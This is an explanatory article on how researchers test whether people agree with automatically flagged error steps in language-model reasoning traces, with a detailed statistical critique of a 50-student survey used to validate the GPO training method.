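# Forced-choice studies of whether people agree with automatically flagged errors in language-model reasoning

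## What is being tested when people are asked about a flagged step

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually writes out its working before it answers a hard question. This text, called a reasoning trace, includes steps such as restating the problem, planning, calculating and sometimes backtracking. When the answer is wrong, researchers often want to know which step made it wrong, and they have built automatic methods that pick out, or flag, one step. To compare the flags with human judgement, some researchers show people a problem, the failed trace and a short list of steps, including the flagged one, and ask which step was critical. How strongly high agreement supports the method depends on what counts as critical under the method, how participants understand the word, and which other steps were on the list.

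Researchers do not agree on what a step is. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping a model's reasoning early, reports that some researchers split the trace at every sentence, others split it at blank lines, and others have a second model divide it. Traces can also be long. In *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), the traces for ten hard mathematics problems averaged 144 sentences, so a list of four steps would leave out nearly everything a reader might have chosen.

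Researchers flag steps partly to improve training, since a wrong final answer doesn't show which of a hundred steps the training should discourage. In *GPO*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) restart the model from the step they flag and train it on the new attempts. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), the model that failed must itself identify the step where the error began. Flags also help with debugging. Zhu, Lai and colleagues note in *HPFA* (2026) that models are poor at finding their own mistakes but can correct them once shown where they are. In *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have the larger aim of oversight, because people will need automatic help to see where the reasoning fails as models take on problems that most people find hard.

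### How a method flags a step

The most direct method is to re-run the model. Researchers cut the trace after each step, let the model finish it many times from there, and count how often it reaches the right answer. If the success rate falls sharply from one cut to the next, the step in between is a suspect. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, call this change the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward):

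advantage = success rate with the step in place − success rate from the text before it

"Success" can mean reaching the correct answer or reaching the same answer as the original trace. Steps that read alike can have very different effects on the probability of success. In one geometry trace, a sentence proposing to check the setup did not change the probability of the model's final answer, while a similar-sounding sentence later on raised it from about 52% to about 94%. The method requires a lot of computation. Du and colleagues used 50 continuations per step, so a 200-step trace would need 10,000.

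A process reward model takes less compute to run. Researchers train this second model on solutions with every step labeled, and it scores each step of a new trace for correctness. It flags the step where the score drops.

Researchers can also skip the special training and ask a general-purpose model which step caused the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on logs from systems in which several AI agents divide a task. Five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Opus 5, named the same step as the benchmark's annotation in 43% to 52% of short logs, which averaged nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of longer logs, which averaged 29.

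The remaining approach is to delete a step and see what changes. Bogdan and colleagues did this in two ways. They swapped a sentence for one with a different meaning and compared the final answers over 100 continuations. They also blocked the model's attention to a sentence (attention is how later text draws on earlier text) and measured the change in each later sentence. The model may write a deleted sentence again, so in *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) first count how many attempts it takes to remove the sentence's content, then measure the effect of its absence.

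### Four meanings of "critical"

These methods differ in what they look for. Suppose a model is asked the price of an $80 coat after a shop takes 25% off, then a further 10% off the reduced price. The right answer is $54, because the first discount brings the price to $60 and the second takes off another $6. Suppose the model writes the trace below, and researchers re-run the model 100 times from each point in it. Starting from the problem alone, the model gets the right answer 80 times.

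| Step | Text | Successes in 100 re-runs from here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I will combine the two discounts into one and take that off the price. | 30 |
| 2 | The first discount alone would save $25. | 30 |
| 3 | Together the discounts are 25% + 10% = 35%. | 5 |
| 4 | 35% of $80 is $28. But can I just add the two percentages? | 15 |
| 5 | Yes, so the coat costs $80 − $28 = $52. | 0 |

The first error in the coat trace is in step 2, because a quarter of $80 is $20, not $25. ProcessBench, by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, also targets the first error. It is a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked only the earliest mistake, because later steps are hard to grade when they follow correctly from a wrong number. A solution with an error can still reach the right answer, as the coat trace does, since no later step uses the $25. Among ProcessBench solutions with right answers, experts found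 a mistake in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for the hardest set, which has Olympiad-level problems.

The answer of $52 rests on the error in step 3, which adds the two discount percentages even though the second discount applies to a smaller price. Work on AI agents often uses "root cause" in roughly this sense. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) leaves out any error that the system repaired before the run ended. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) has a model check whether a later step fixed each candidate error and whether an unbroken causal path leads from that error to the failure. No later step fixed the slip in step 2, but no such path leads from it to the wrong answer.

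Step 4 is the last point from which the model could still have succeeded. It adds no mistake and even raises the right question, which the model goes on to answer correctly in 15 re-runs. Where this point falls depends on how many re-runs the researchers make and how few successes they accept as enough. It can also come before any visible mistake. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, restarted failed traces of a small DeepSeek model from the last valid step before the reasoning went wrong. In a little over 20% of the traces, at least one new attempt reached the right answer. In the others, the model may already have been unable to recover while every line was still sound, though more attempts might have succeeded in some of them. Late in a trace, recovery is often no longer possible. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026),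 in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often commit to an answer in a single step, well before they stop writing, and that the steps after it leave the answer's probability unchanged.

Removing step 1 changes what follows more than removing any other step. Step 1 is not an error, since one can combine the discounts by multiplying 0.75 by 0.90. But if researchers delete it and keep the model from writing it again, the model will probably apply the discounts one after the other, and steps 3 to 5 will never appear. If they delete step 3 and leave the plan in place, the model adds the percentages again in most re-runs. Bogdan and colleagues found similarly that, in real traces, planning and backtracking sentences affected the final answer more than calculations did. When they instead forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect.

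Some definitions fall between these meanings. Zhu, Lai and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest step whose replacement could lead to a right answer. Read strictly, that is step 1 in the coat trace and the first step of almost any trace on a problem the model sometimes solves. In practice, they test only places where the failed trace departs from a successful one. Du and colleagues describe a different mismatch. A step that works out part of a logical expression may be necessary, in the sense that a different result would have made the answer wrong, yet have zero advantage because the model gets the expression right from any starting point.

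If a survey asks only for the "critical" step, a reader who chooses step 3 and a method that flags step 4 can both be right, because the reader may take "critical" to mean something other than what the method detects. Agreement can also mislead, because the reader may pick a step for its obvious mistake when the method flagged it for some other reason.

### Forced choice and the correction for guessing

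In a forced-choice question, a participant must pick exactly one option and cannot answer "I don't know". The options other than the flagged step are called distractors. Someone who guesses blindly among *m* options picks the flagged step with probability 1/*m*. This chance rate is 25% with four options and 50% with two.

An agreement rate includes some of these lucky hits. To remove them, suppose that a share *k* of participants recognises the flagged step and everyone else guesses. The expected agreement *p* is then

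*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*

and solving for *k* gives the correction for guessing:

*k* = (*p* − 1/*m*) / (1 − 1/*m*)

If 70 of 100 people choose the flagged step from four options, the agreement rate corrected for guessing is (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60. On this model, 60 people recognised the step and 40 guessed, 10 of them correctly. Examiners get the same number by subtracting a third of the wrong answers from the right ones (70 − 30/3). *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023) traces this rule to 1924. Agreement of 25% corrects to zero, and lower agreement gives a negative figure, which would suggest that people were drawn to one of the distractors.

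The formula assumes that guessers treat all the options alike. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026) use the same model in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* and state that it leaves out informed guessing and the ruling out of distractors. Both matter a good deal here. If readers can see that two of the four steps are harmless, the chance rate is 50%, and the same 70% agreement corrects to only 40%. Weak distractors are common even in professional examinations. In *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009) counted a distractor as non-functioning if, among other things, fewer than 5% of examinees chose it. Of 514 questions from nursing tests, 47% had at most one functioning distractor. In a reasoning trace, a step that only restates the problem is probably a distractor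 that nobody picks.

The correction can also subtract too much, because it assumes that everyone who chose another step was guessing. That is a fair approximation in an examination, where the other options are wrong. But in a survey about a trace, the 30 people who chose a different step may all have had good reasons. If so, perhaps nobody guessed, and the uncorrected 70% better describes what people thought.

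### Plausibility and faithfulness

A flag is a very short explanation: the model failed because of this step. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model arrived at its output. A survey of readers directly measures a flag's plausibility.

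Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should have no part in testing an explanation's faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They worry most about explanations that are convincing but untrue of the model, such as one a judge relies on when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The usual alternative to human judgement is to intervene on the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) follows Jacovi and Goldberg and calls for a check that could refute the explanation. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes such checks as proxies that rest on different assumptions, so their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

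Agreement is better evidence for some kinds of flag than for others. Whether a step contains the first error is a question of arithmetic or logic that a competent reader can settle without knowing anything about the model, so agreement among experts is good evidence that the flag is correct. A reader can also trace a wrong number through the text and judge whether the written answer depends on it, although the model may have reached that answer by a route the text does not show. The last point from which the model could still recover and the effect of deleting a step are facts about the model's behaviour across many runs, and the reader sees only one. Agreement on these is evidence of faithfulness only if participants understood "critical" as the method defines it and the wording of a step reveals its effect on the model.

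Du and colleagues tested that second assumption with models in place of human readers. They asked several Qwen models to rate the importance of steps from the text alone and compared the ratings with the results of re-runs. The best model scored about one-ninth of the ceiling set by noise in the re-runs. Models that the researchers trained for the task reached roughly half the ceiling on traces with a wrong answer, but only 10% to 20% of it on traces with a right one. Even the higher figure may overstate their ability, because the influential step in a failed trace is often the line that states the final answer, which is easy to spot. The largest of these models had 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a stronger model or a good mathematician might judge the steps better from the text.

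## The GPO study: fifty students and five failed reasoning traces

Yu and colleagues developed GPO (Guided Pivotal Optimization), which trains a language model on new attempts that start from a flagged step. In a side study, they showed 50 college students five failed reasoning traces and asked them to choose the critical step in each from four options. Depending on the problem, between 44% and 88% of the students chose the step that GPO had flagged, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But GPO flags the step where the model's chance of success rises most, while the students answered a question about the model's failure. Five traces are also a very small sample for judging a method.

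### The largest rise in success

To flag a step, Yu and colleagues first cut the trace at its line breaks. They join any piece of fewer than 30 words to the one before it and allow at most 10 or 15 steps, depending on the type of training, with any remaining text going into the last step. They then re-run the model several times from the end of each step, and the share of correct answers is an estimate of *Q*, the model's expected success from that point. GPO flags the step with the largest advantage, which means the largest rise in *Q* over the previous step. Suppose a failed trace has four steps and the model writes four continuations from each point:

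| Point in the trace | Correct answers out of 4 | *Q* | Change in *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 1 | 0.25 | |
| After step 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| After step 2 | 2 | 0.50 | +0.25 |
| After step 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| After step 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPO flags step 2, after which the model is most likely to succeed. Someone looking for the place where the trace went wrong would choose step 3, after which the model never succeeds. The result is even odder for the coat trace from the previous section. Its success rate rises only at step 4, which raises doubt about whether the two percentages can be added. GPO would therefore flag this healthy doubt, while most readers would probably blame step 3, where the model adds the percentages.

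The rule makes sense for training, because GPO keeps the flagged step and has the model continue from there. About half of the new attempts succeed after step 2 in the table, so the model can learn from good and bad continuations of the same text. Every attempt fails after step 3, which leaves no success to learn from. The rule is harder to interpret as a diagnosis. A failed trace ends with a success rate of zero, and the rate may never rise before then. If it never rises, the largest advantage belongs to a step that didn't change the rate or to the one that lowered it least.

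Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) took similar measurements but applied the opposite rule. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, they restarted AI coding agents from many points in their failed runs and defined the decisive step as the one with the largest fall in the chance of success. Even this definition often differs from a reader's choice. A person with a software background marked the first mistake in some of the runs, and the chance of success did not fall at 5 of the 10 marked steps that the researchers tested.

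Yu and colleagues introduce GPO with a problem that reads "It was Sept. 1st, 2021 a week ago" and asks for the date 24 hours later. The correct answer is September 9. GPO flags step 2 because only continuations from that step reached the correct answer, so the estimated success rate rose at step 2 and fell back to zero at step 3. The same problem became the first item in the survey, again with step 2 flagged. In the trace that the students read, the model correctly works out in step 2 that today is September 8 but begins to doubt that today's date matters, and in step 3 it decides that the date does not matter. A student could reasonably choose step 2 because the misreading starts there, whereas GPO flags it because the model could still have succeeded from there. That choice counts as agreement in the survey, even though the reasons are nearly opposite.

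### How noisy a flag from four samples can be

Yu and colleagues used four continuations per step in their training experiments but don't say how many they used for the survey. If they also used four there, *Q* could take only five values, and the whole rise in the table above would come from one extra correct answer.

Chance can easily hide such a rise when researchers draw only a few continuations. Suppose the model's true success rate is 25% after step 1 and 50% after step 2. With four continuations from each point, researchers would see a rise about 66% of the time, no change 22% of the time and a fall 13% of the time. With 64 from each point, they would see a rise more than 99% of the time.

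Chance can also make the estimated success rate rise when the true rate hasn't changed. If the true rate is 50% after every step, estimates from four continuations per point will still show a rise of at least 0.25 at any given step in 36% of cases, and a rise of at least 0.5 in 14% of cases. Since GPO takes the largest of these differences across the trace, it will nearly always find a step to flag in a trace with ten unimportant steps. An estimate of zero is also unreliable, because a point from which the model succeeds 30% of the time will produce four failures in a row 24% of the time. In the date example, the true success rate after step 1 cannot have been zero, because the model got from step 1 to step 2 and sometimes succeeded from there.

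Researchers who care about the exact location use more samples and some kind of filter. Shen and colleagues began with 8 restarts at each point they checked and raised this to 32 on both sides of the largest fall. They also smoothed the curve, since the raw differences of a noisy curve include falls that are not real. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for sudden falls at single tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They drew 64 continuations at each position and counted a fall only if it passed a threshold that allows for sampling error:

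fall > 0.1 + 1.645 × (standard error of the difference)

With four continuations, this test would reject both changes in the table. The drop from 0.50 to 0 would need to exceed 0.51, and the rise of 0.25 from 0.25 would need to be about 0.64. The formula is rough for such small samples, but four continuations are clearly too few to locate a change of this size with confidence.

This noise matters less in training than in a survey. Yu and colleagues trained on thousands of problems, so the average is still useful even when many flags are badly placed. The survey used only five traces, so one badly placed flag affects a fifth of the results. Yu and colleagues also tested 2 to 16 continuations per step and found that accuracy generally improved with more, levelling off at around 12.

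More samples would not turn *Q* into a measure of whether a step is correct, either. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used eight continuations per step to locate the first error in ProcessBench solutions, where human experts had already marked it. On problems that the models usually solved, the estimated position was often wrong, and usually too late, because the models at first repaired the mistake and failed only after making more errors. Correct steps can also get low scores because the model goes wrong later, as *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes. In one trace that Ko and colleagues examined, the success rate fell sharply at two tokens, neither of which was part of the number the model had miscalculated.

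### What the students saw

For each of the five items, Yu and colleagues showed students the type of task, the problem, the correct answer and the model's trace with numbered steps. The problems were a date puzzle, a question about causes, a counting question and two arithmetic word problems. All five traces ended in a wrong answer. Students chose from four steps listed below the trace. GPO had flagged one, and the researchers had drawn the other three at random from the rest of the trace. The reported totals cover only one set of four options per item, so all 50 students appear to have seen the same options. Participation was voluntary, and the university's ethics office exempted the study from review.

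The traces had between 6 and 12 steps, many of them shorter than 30 words, so the researchers cannot have divided the survey traces by the rule they give for training. A different division changes which text a flag covers. In the date puzzle, for example, a slightly earlier cut would have put the correct inference and the first doubt into separate steps.

The researchers designed the survey to take about five minutes. By a rough count, the problems and traces total 1,900 words, which take nearly eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute, without time to think. Some students may therefore have skimmed the traces and compared the four listed steps, where an obviously wrong number or a final answer stands out. The paper doesn't give the students' actual completion times or their background in mathematics.

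Giving the students the correct answer was reasonable because it spared them from solving each problem first. It probably also encouraged them to look for an error, the place where the trace departs from that answer. GPO's rule instead selects the point with the best prospects relative to the one before.

The paper words the students' task in three ways:

| Place in the paper | What the students had to choose |
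|---|---|
| Main text | "the most critical point during the reasoning process for the final answer" |
| Description of the setup in the appendix | "the most critical in LLM's reasoning towards the result" |
| Prompt printed with each item | "which step you prefer that is more critical to the LLM's failure" |

The main text and the setup description are neutral about success and failure, so a student following them could choose a step that brought the model close to the right answer. The item prompt, which Yu and colleagues print as the participants' task, asks about failure. Its wording points towards the fall in the success rate or a visible mistake. It also asks which step the student "prefers", which might mean the one they would defend as the cause or just the one they find most striking. None of the three defines "critical". If the students answered the printed prompt, the survey measured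 how often GPO's flag matched their idea of what made the model fail.

### What the agreement rates show

The results were:

| Item | Students who chose the flagged step | Number out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Date puzzle | 44% | 22 |
| 2. Question about causes | 68% | 34 |
| 3. Counting objects | 88% | 44 |
| 4. Driving time | 76% | 38 |
| 5. Pet insurance | 56% | 28 |

On every item, the flagged step was the most popular option. Yu and colleagues conclude that GPO's critical steps show "a strong alignment" with human judgement, and they describe the survey as qualitative validation of the method's core mechanism. In their NeurIPS slides, they call the result "a strong correlation", although the paper reports no correlation coefficient.

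The paper does not average the five rates or give a margin of error. The calculations below are not in the paper and use only its published percentages. The mean agreement rate is 66.4%, or about 55% after the correction for guessing.

Agreement was above chance even on the date puzzle, the weakest item, where 22 of the 50 students (44%) chose the flagged step. If all 50 had guessed at random among the four options, 12 or 13 would have chosen it on average, and the probability of 22 or more choosing it is about 0.003. Agreement on the other four items was much further above chance. But if students could rule out two of the date puzzle's wrong options at a glance, the chance rate would be 50%, and 44% would not exceed it.

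How precisely the survey measures agreement depends on what one wants to generalise to. One approach is to treat the 250 answers as 250 independent observations. The standard error is then

√(0.664 × 0.336 / 250) = 0.030

and the 95% confidence interval runs from 60.5% to 72.3%. This describes, roughly, what would happen if the researchers gave the same five items to other students like these.

The other approach treats the five items as a sample of all the items the researchers could have made, which leaves only five observations: 44%, 68%, 88%, 76% and 56%. Their standard deviation is 17.1 percentage points, so the standard error of the mean is 17.1/√5, or 7.7 points. With so few observations, the interval has to extend 2.78 standard errors to each side of the mean, from about 45% to about 88%. After correcting for guessing, the interval is 27% to 84%.

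Yu and colleagues draw a conclusion about GPO, which has to flag steps in thousands of traces that the students never saw, so the wider interval is the relevant one. Agreement varied too much between items to be explained by which students took part. Taken separately, the date puzzle has an interval of about 31% to 58%, and the counting question has one of 76% to 94%. Agreement clearly depends on the trace, on the steps drawn as distractors, or on both, and another five traces could easily have a different average.

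Psychologists have long faced this problem with the pictures or sentences they show to participants. Brysbaert and Debeer (2025), in *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, illustrate it with invented data in which ten younger and ten older people rate ten young faces. The younger group's ratings are significantly higher in an analysis that treats only the people as a sample (p = 0.029), but not in an analysis by face (p = 0.106). This is because most of the gap came from one face that the younger group happened to like, so the result might have disappeared with other faces.

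The same thing happens when researchers test language models on related questions. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 arithmetic problems from a benchmark that produces many variants of each template. When each problem came from a different template, a model's score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The standard deviation rose to 9.2 points when the set contained ten variants each of ten templates. The usual formula for independent problems gave intervals of about the same width in both cases, so the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that accounting for such groups of related questions can more than triple the standard error. In the GPO survey, the standard error is about 2.6 times as large when calculated from the five items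 instead of the 250 answers.

Survey statisticians express this loss as a design effect, which Qiu gives as 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per item and *ρ* measures how much more alike answers to the same item are than answers to different items. In the GPO survey *ρ* is only about 0.11, but with 50 answers per item the variance is six or seven times what it would be if the answers were independent. For estimating how often people agree with GPO in general, the 250 answers give about as much information as 38 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of students answering the same five items would shrink the interval only from about ±21 points to ±20.

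The wider interval assumes that the item rates are roughly normally distributed, which nobody can check with five values. It also assumes that the five items are a random sample, but Yu and colleagues do not explain how they chose them. If they picked traces in which the flag looked sensible, the true average could be lower than the interval suggests. Each student also answered all five items, and some may have agreed with GPO more often than others throughout. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, which addresses the same problem in brain imaging, recommends a model that treats both people and items as random samples. It regards an analysis by item as better than ignoring the items, but not as a full substitute for that model. Fitting the model requires each student's individual answers, and Yu and colleagues report only totals.

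Agreement is still significantly above the nominal 25% in the stricter analysis, where a test of the five rates gives a p-value of about 0.006. If the items are reasonably representative, people choose GPO's step more often than they would by guessing, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a little under half to nearly 90%.

The survey also doesn't show whether the result depends on GPO's particular method. It included no other flagging method, so the students compared GPO's step only with steps drawn at random, many of which restate the problem or carry out a harmless calculation. Almost any method that finds a noticeable place in the trace would do well against those. A method that flags the largest fall in *Q*, or a general-purpose model asked to find the first error, might have matched or beaten GPO on these traces.

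### Training from flagged and from random steps

The paper's training experiments provide stronger evidence for GPO, and one of them compares it with a rival method. Restarting a model partway through its own attempts might help wherever the restart happens, so Yu and colleagues compared GPO with restarts from randomly chosen steps, an idea they took from an earlier training method called Satori. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and tested it on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. They averaged each result over three training runs.

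| Training method | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6% |
| PPO | 79.6% |
| PPO with restarts from random steps | 79.9% |
| PPO with restarts from GPO's flagged steps | 87.9% |

Random restarts added almost nothing to ordinary PPO, while restarts from the flagged steps added about eight points, or 40 of the 500 problems, which is well outside the sampling error for a test of that size. GPO also did better than random restarts on a set of general reasoning tasks, though by less. Across five training algorithms and seven test sets, adding GPO improved accuracy in all 35 comparisons with ordinary training, by 0.5 to 8.2 points. The two AIME sets have only 30 problems each, so a gain of 3.3 points there is one more problem solved.

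This is good evidence that the flags, though noisy, contain information useful for training, but it doesn't show that the flagged step caused the failure. A restart works well from a point where the model has a real chance of both succeeding and failing, and that point can be just before the mistake or far from it. The training result would be just as strong if the students had agreed with GPO no more often than chance.

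Yu and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the survey supports their account of where the improvements come from. Testing this would require an experiment that links agreement to training, such as training one model from the flagged steps that readers also consider critical and another from the flagged steps that readers reject. If both models improved equally, agreement would not explain the gains. Yu and colleagues note that human judgement of critical steps is expensive and hard to scale, and they call for automated ways to assess the flags.

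The distinction matters more for another use that Yu and colleagues suggest: highlighting critical steps could help people understand how a model reached its conclusion and check whether it was right. Someone checking the reasoning wants to find the faulty step, but a flag on the largest rise in success can instead lead them to a sound step just before it. The accuracy gains from training don't show how often that happens.

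## The five GPO questions examined one by one

On all five survey items, GPO flagged the earliest faulty step among the four listed. A student who looked for the earliest fault on the list would therefore have agreed with GPO every time, even without sharing its idea of a critical step. On three items, the fault arguably began earlier, in a step that the random draw had left off the list. Yu and colleagues print every trace with its options and votes, so readers can check this. The table below converts their percentages into numbers of students.

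| Item | Steps in the trace | Votes for the flagged step | Votes for the other options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Date puzzle | 12 | Step 2: 22 | Step 3: 16, step 11: 9, step 5: 3 |
| 2. Coffee shop | 8 | Step 4: 34 | Step 5: 11, step 6: 4, step 1: 1 |
| 3. Counting objects | 6 | Step 4: 44 | Step 6: 3, step 2: 2, step 5: 1 |
| 4. Driving time | 10 | Step 6: 38 | Step 3: 7, step 4: 5, step 9: 0 |
| 5. Pet insurance | 10 | Step 8: 28 | Step 10: 15, step 6: 4, step 4: 3 |

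### The date puzzle

The model answers September 2, the day after September 1, instead of September 9. Its reasoning first treats today's date as possibly irrelevant in step 2, then sets it aside in step 3. Everything after that follows from this misreading. In step 8, which was not on the list, the model reaches the correct option but rejects it because it is eight days after September 1.

Steps 2 and 3 could both reasonably be called critical, since the misreading first appears in step 2 and becomes final in step 3. The vote was 22 to 16. If students in general chose the two steps equally often, a gap at least this large would still occur in about 42% of samples with 38 votes split between them. The sample of 50 students is therefore too small to show that either step is more popular.

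The two steps together received 38 of the 50 votes. Most students therefore roughly agreed on where the mistake was, but they may have disagreed about whether "critical" meant the step where it began or the step where the model committed to it. Another nine chose step 11, which gives the final answer. Only three chose step 5, where the model correctly rules out a date in March 2022.

### The coffee shop

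In the second problem, a coffee shop makes a profit on any day when at least one person orders coffee. Drew and three other regulars all order on Tuesday, as they usually do. The task is to predict whether a typical person would say Drew's order caused the profit. The correct answer is yes, but the model's answer is no.

This "correct" answer reflects public opinion. The story appears in the causal judgement task of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. According to *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025), the task's 190 stories come from 30 papers that used experiments to find out what people would answer. The model's reasoning instead requires a cause to be necessary, and Drew's order wasn't, because the other three orders would have produced the profit without it. That is a respectable view of causation, but it awkwardly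 implies that none of the four customers caused the profit.

People evidently don't judge by necessity alone. In a companion story from the same task, a circuit breaker fails only if four people switch on their lamps at once, and all four do. Each lamp was necessary, yet the recorded answer is that Jim's lamp did not cause the failure. Some of these stories may have no single right answer. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a harder successor to part of the collection, 45 of the 142 causal judgement questions are labeled "Ambiguous".

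The faulty step is correspondingly hard to find. It could be step 1, where the model restates the question without the typical person and never mentions them again. If the model failed because it answered a different question, the failure began there, but only one student chose that step. The faulty step could also be step 3, where the model first observes that the shop would have made a profit without Drew. The observation is true and the rest of the argument builds on it, but step 3 was not on the list. GPO flagged step 4, where the model turns the observation into a rule that a cause should be necessary. Steps 5 and 6 restate the same argument.

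So a student who had spotted the argument would have found it in three of the four options. These received 34, 11 and 4 votes, in the order in which the steps appear. Students seem to have preferred the step where the bad idea first appears. If step 3 had been an option, some of the 34 might have chosen it, although others could fairly have objected that it contains nothing false.

### Counting objects

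The third problem is to count the objects in a list: a microwave, a lamp, four cars, a stove, a toaster and a bed. The answer is nine. The model counts the microwave and the lamp correctly in step 2 and adds four for the cars in step 3, which makes six. The stove should bring the total to seven in step 4, but the model gives five, then six for the toaster and seven for the bed. Its double-check in step 5 repeats the wrong totals, and its answer in step 6 is seven.

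This is the only item with one obvious error and no other strong candidate. Step 4 contains the first error and the one that produced the answer, and 44 of the 50 students chose it.

Yet the flag seems to conflict with GPO's own rule, which picks the largest rise in the chance of success. After step 3 the count is still right, so most continuations should reach nine. After step 4 the model has announced a total of seven and can recover only by catching its mistake, so its success rate should fall. Perhaps the estimates were noisy, as they often are with four continuations, or perhaps the model did unexpectedly badly when restarted after step 3. Yu and colleagues give no success rates for the survey traces, so the reason is unclear. This item had the highest agreement of the five, even though its flag fits the method's definition least well. The date puzzle, which the paper uses to explain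 the definition, had the lowest agreement.

### Driving time

Jeremy drives 600 miles at 50 miles per hour, which takes 12 hours, or 720 minutes. He rests for 15 minutes after every two hours of driving, so he stops five times, after hours 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. He doesn't stop after hour 12 because he has arrived. His car uses 33.3 gallons, and he refuels for 10 minutes after every 15 gallons, so he refuels twice.

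720 + (5 × 15) + (2 × 10) = 815 minutes

The model gets 830 because it divides 12 hours by two and counts six rest stops. The students could see the correct answer, which differs from the model's by 15 minutes, the length of one rest stop. Subtracting one answer from the other was enough to lead them to the error.

The model makes this mistake in two places. Steps 1 to 4 are a plan, and steps 5 to 10 carry it out. In step 2 the model plans to divide the driving time by two to get the number of rest stops, and in step 6 it does so. GPO flagged step 6, which 38 students chose. Step 2 was not on the list, though someone looking for the first error could reasonably have marked it because it already contains the faulty method. However, the model could still have accounted for the last stop falling at the destination when it carried out the plan.

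Twelve students chose step 3 or step 4, the remaining parts of the plan on the list. Step 3 does contain a slip, a plan to divide the fuel used by the tank's capacity, which the problem never gives. The slip causes no later error, because step 8 correctly divides by 15 gallons. Step 4 contains no mistake. Some of the twelve may have thought the plan was at fault and chosen the nearest part of it on the list. Nobody chose step 9, which correctly gives two refuelling stops.

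GPO's flag is puzzling here too. The plan made six stops likely from step 2 on, so it is hard to see how counting six stops would improve the model's chances.

### Pet insurance

Tom has paid $20 a month for 24 months, a total of $480, to insure his cat. Surgery costs $5,000, and the insurer pays 80% of it, leaving Tom to pay $1,000. He has spent $1,480 in all, which is $3,520 less than the $5,000 he would have spent without insurance.

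The trace contains several faults, and the students' options covered only two of them:

| Step | What the model does | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Plans to subtract 20% of the bill from the bill and calls the result Tom's share, though it is the insurer's | No |
| 3 | Plans to find the savings by subtracting Tom's share from the premiums | No |
| 8 | Carries out that plan: $480 − $1,000 = −$520 | Yes |
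| 9 | Notices that a negative saving makes no sense and starts again | No |
| 10 | Tries a new formula and gets $520 | Yes |

The confusion in step 2 is the first error, but it has no effect because the model later calculates both shares correctly. Step 3 is a more plausible source of the problem, because it sets up a comparison between two things Tom pays for, when the saving depends on what he would have paid without insurance. GPO flagged step 8, where this comparison produces an absurd result.

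The final answer comes from step 10. The new formula appears to subtract Tom's share and the premiums from the price of the surgery, which would correctly give $5,000 − $1,000 − $480 = $3,520. But the model uses the insurer's $4,000 instead of Tom's $1,000. The 15 students who chose step 10 had a strong case, because the model had already rejected the result of step 8 and then made a new mistake in step 10.

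There is also a case for step 8. Subtracting $4,000 from $5,000 leaves Tom's $1,000, so the model compares the same two amounts as before in the opposite order, and the $520 is the old answer with its sign changed. The vote was 28 to 15. If the two steps were equally popular, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so even this lead may be due to chance.

GPO's rule can explain this flag. Before step 8, the model was following a bad plan and had not detected the error. The negative saving led it to reconsider, which could well have raised its chance of reaching $3,520. If so, GPO flagged step 8 because the absurd result raised that chance, while the students who chose the step most likely did so because the result was absurd.

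### What the random draw left out

It is unsurprising that three steps are missing, because the distractors were drawn at random. In the table, a rival is a step that a reader could defend as critical or, for the counting problem, the step that comes closest. In a trace of *K* steps, the three distractors come from the *K* − 1 steps that GPO did not flag, so any particular rival appears on the list with probability 3/(*K* − 1).

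| Item | Rival to the flagged step | Chance of being on the list | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date puzzle | Step 3 | 3/11 = 27% | Yes |
| Coffee shop | Step 3 | 3/7 = 43% | No |
| Counting objects | Step 5 | 3/5 = 60% | Yes |
| Driving time | Step 2 | 3/9 = 33% | No |
| Pet insurance | Step 3 | 3/9 = 33% | No |
| Pet insurance | Step 10 | 3/9 = 33% | Yes |

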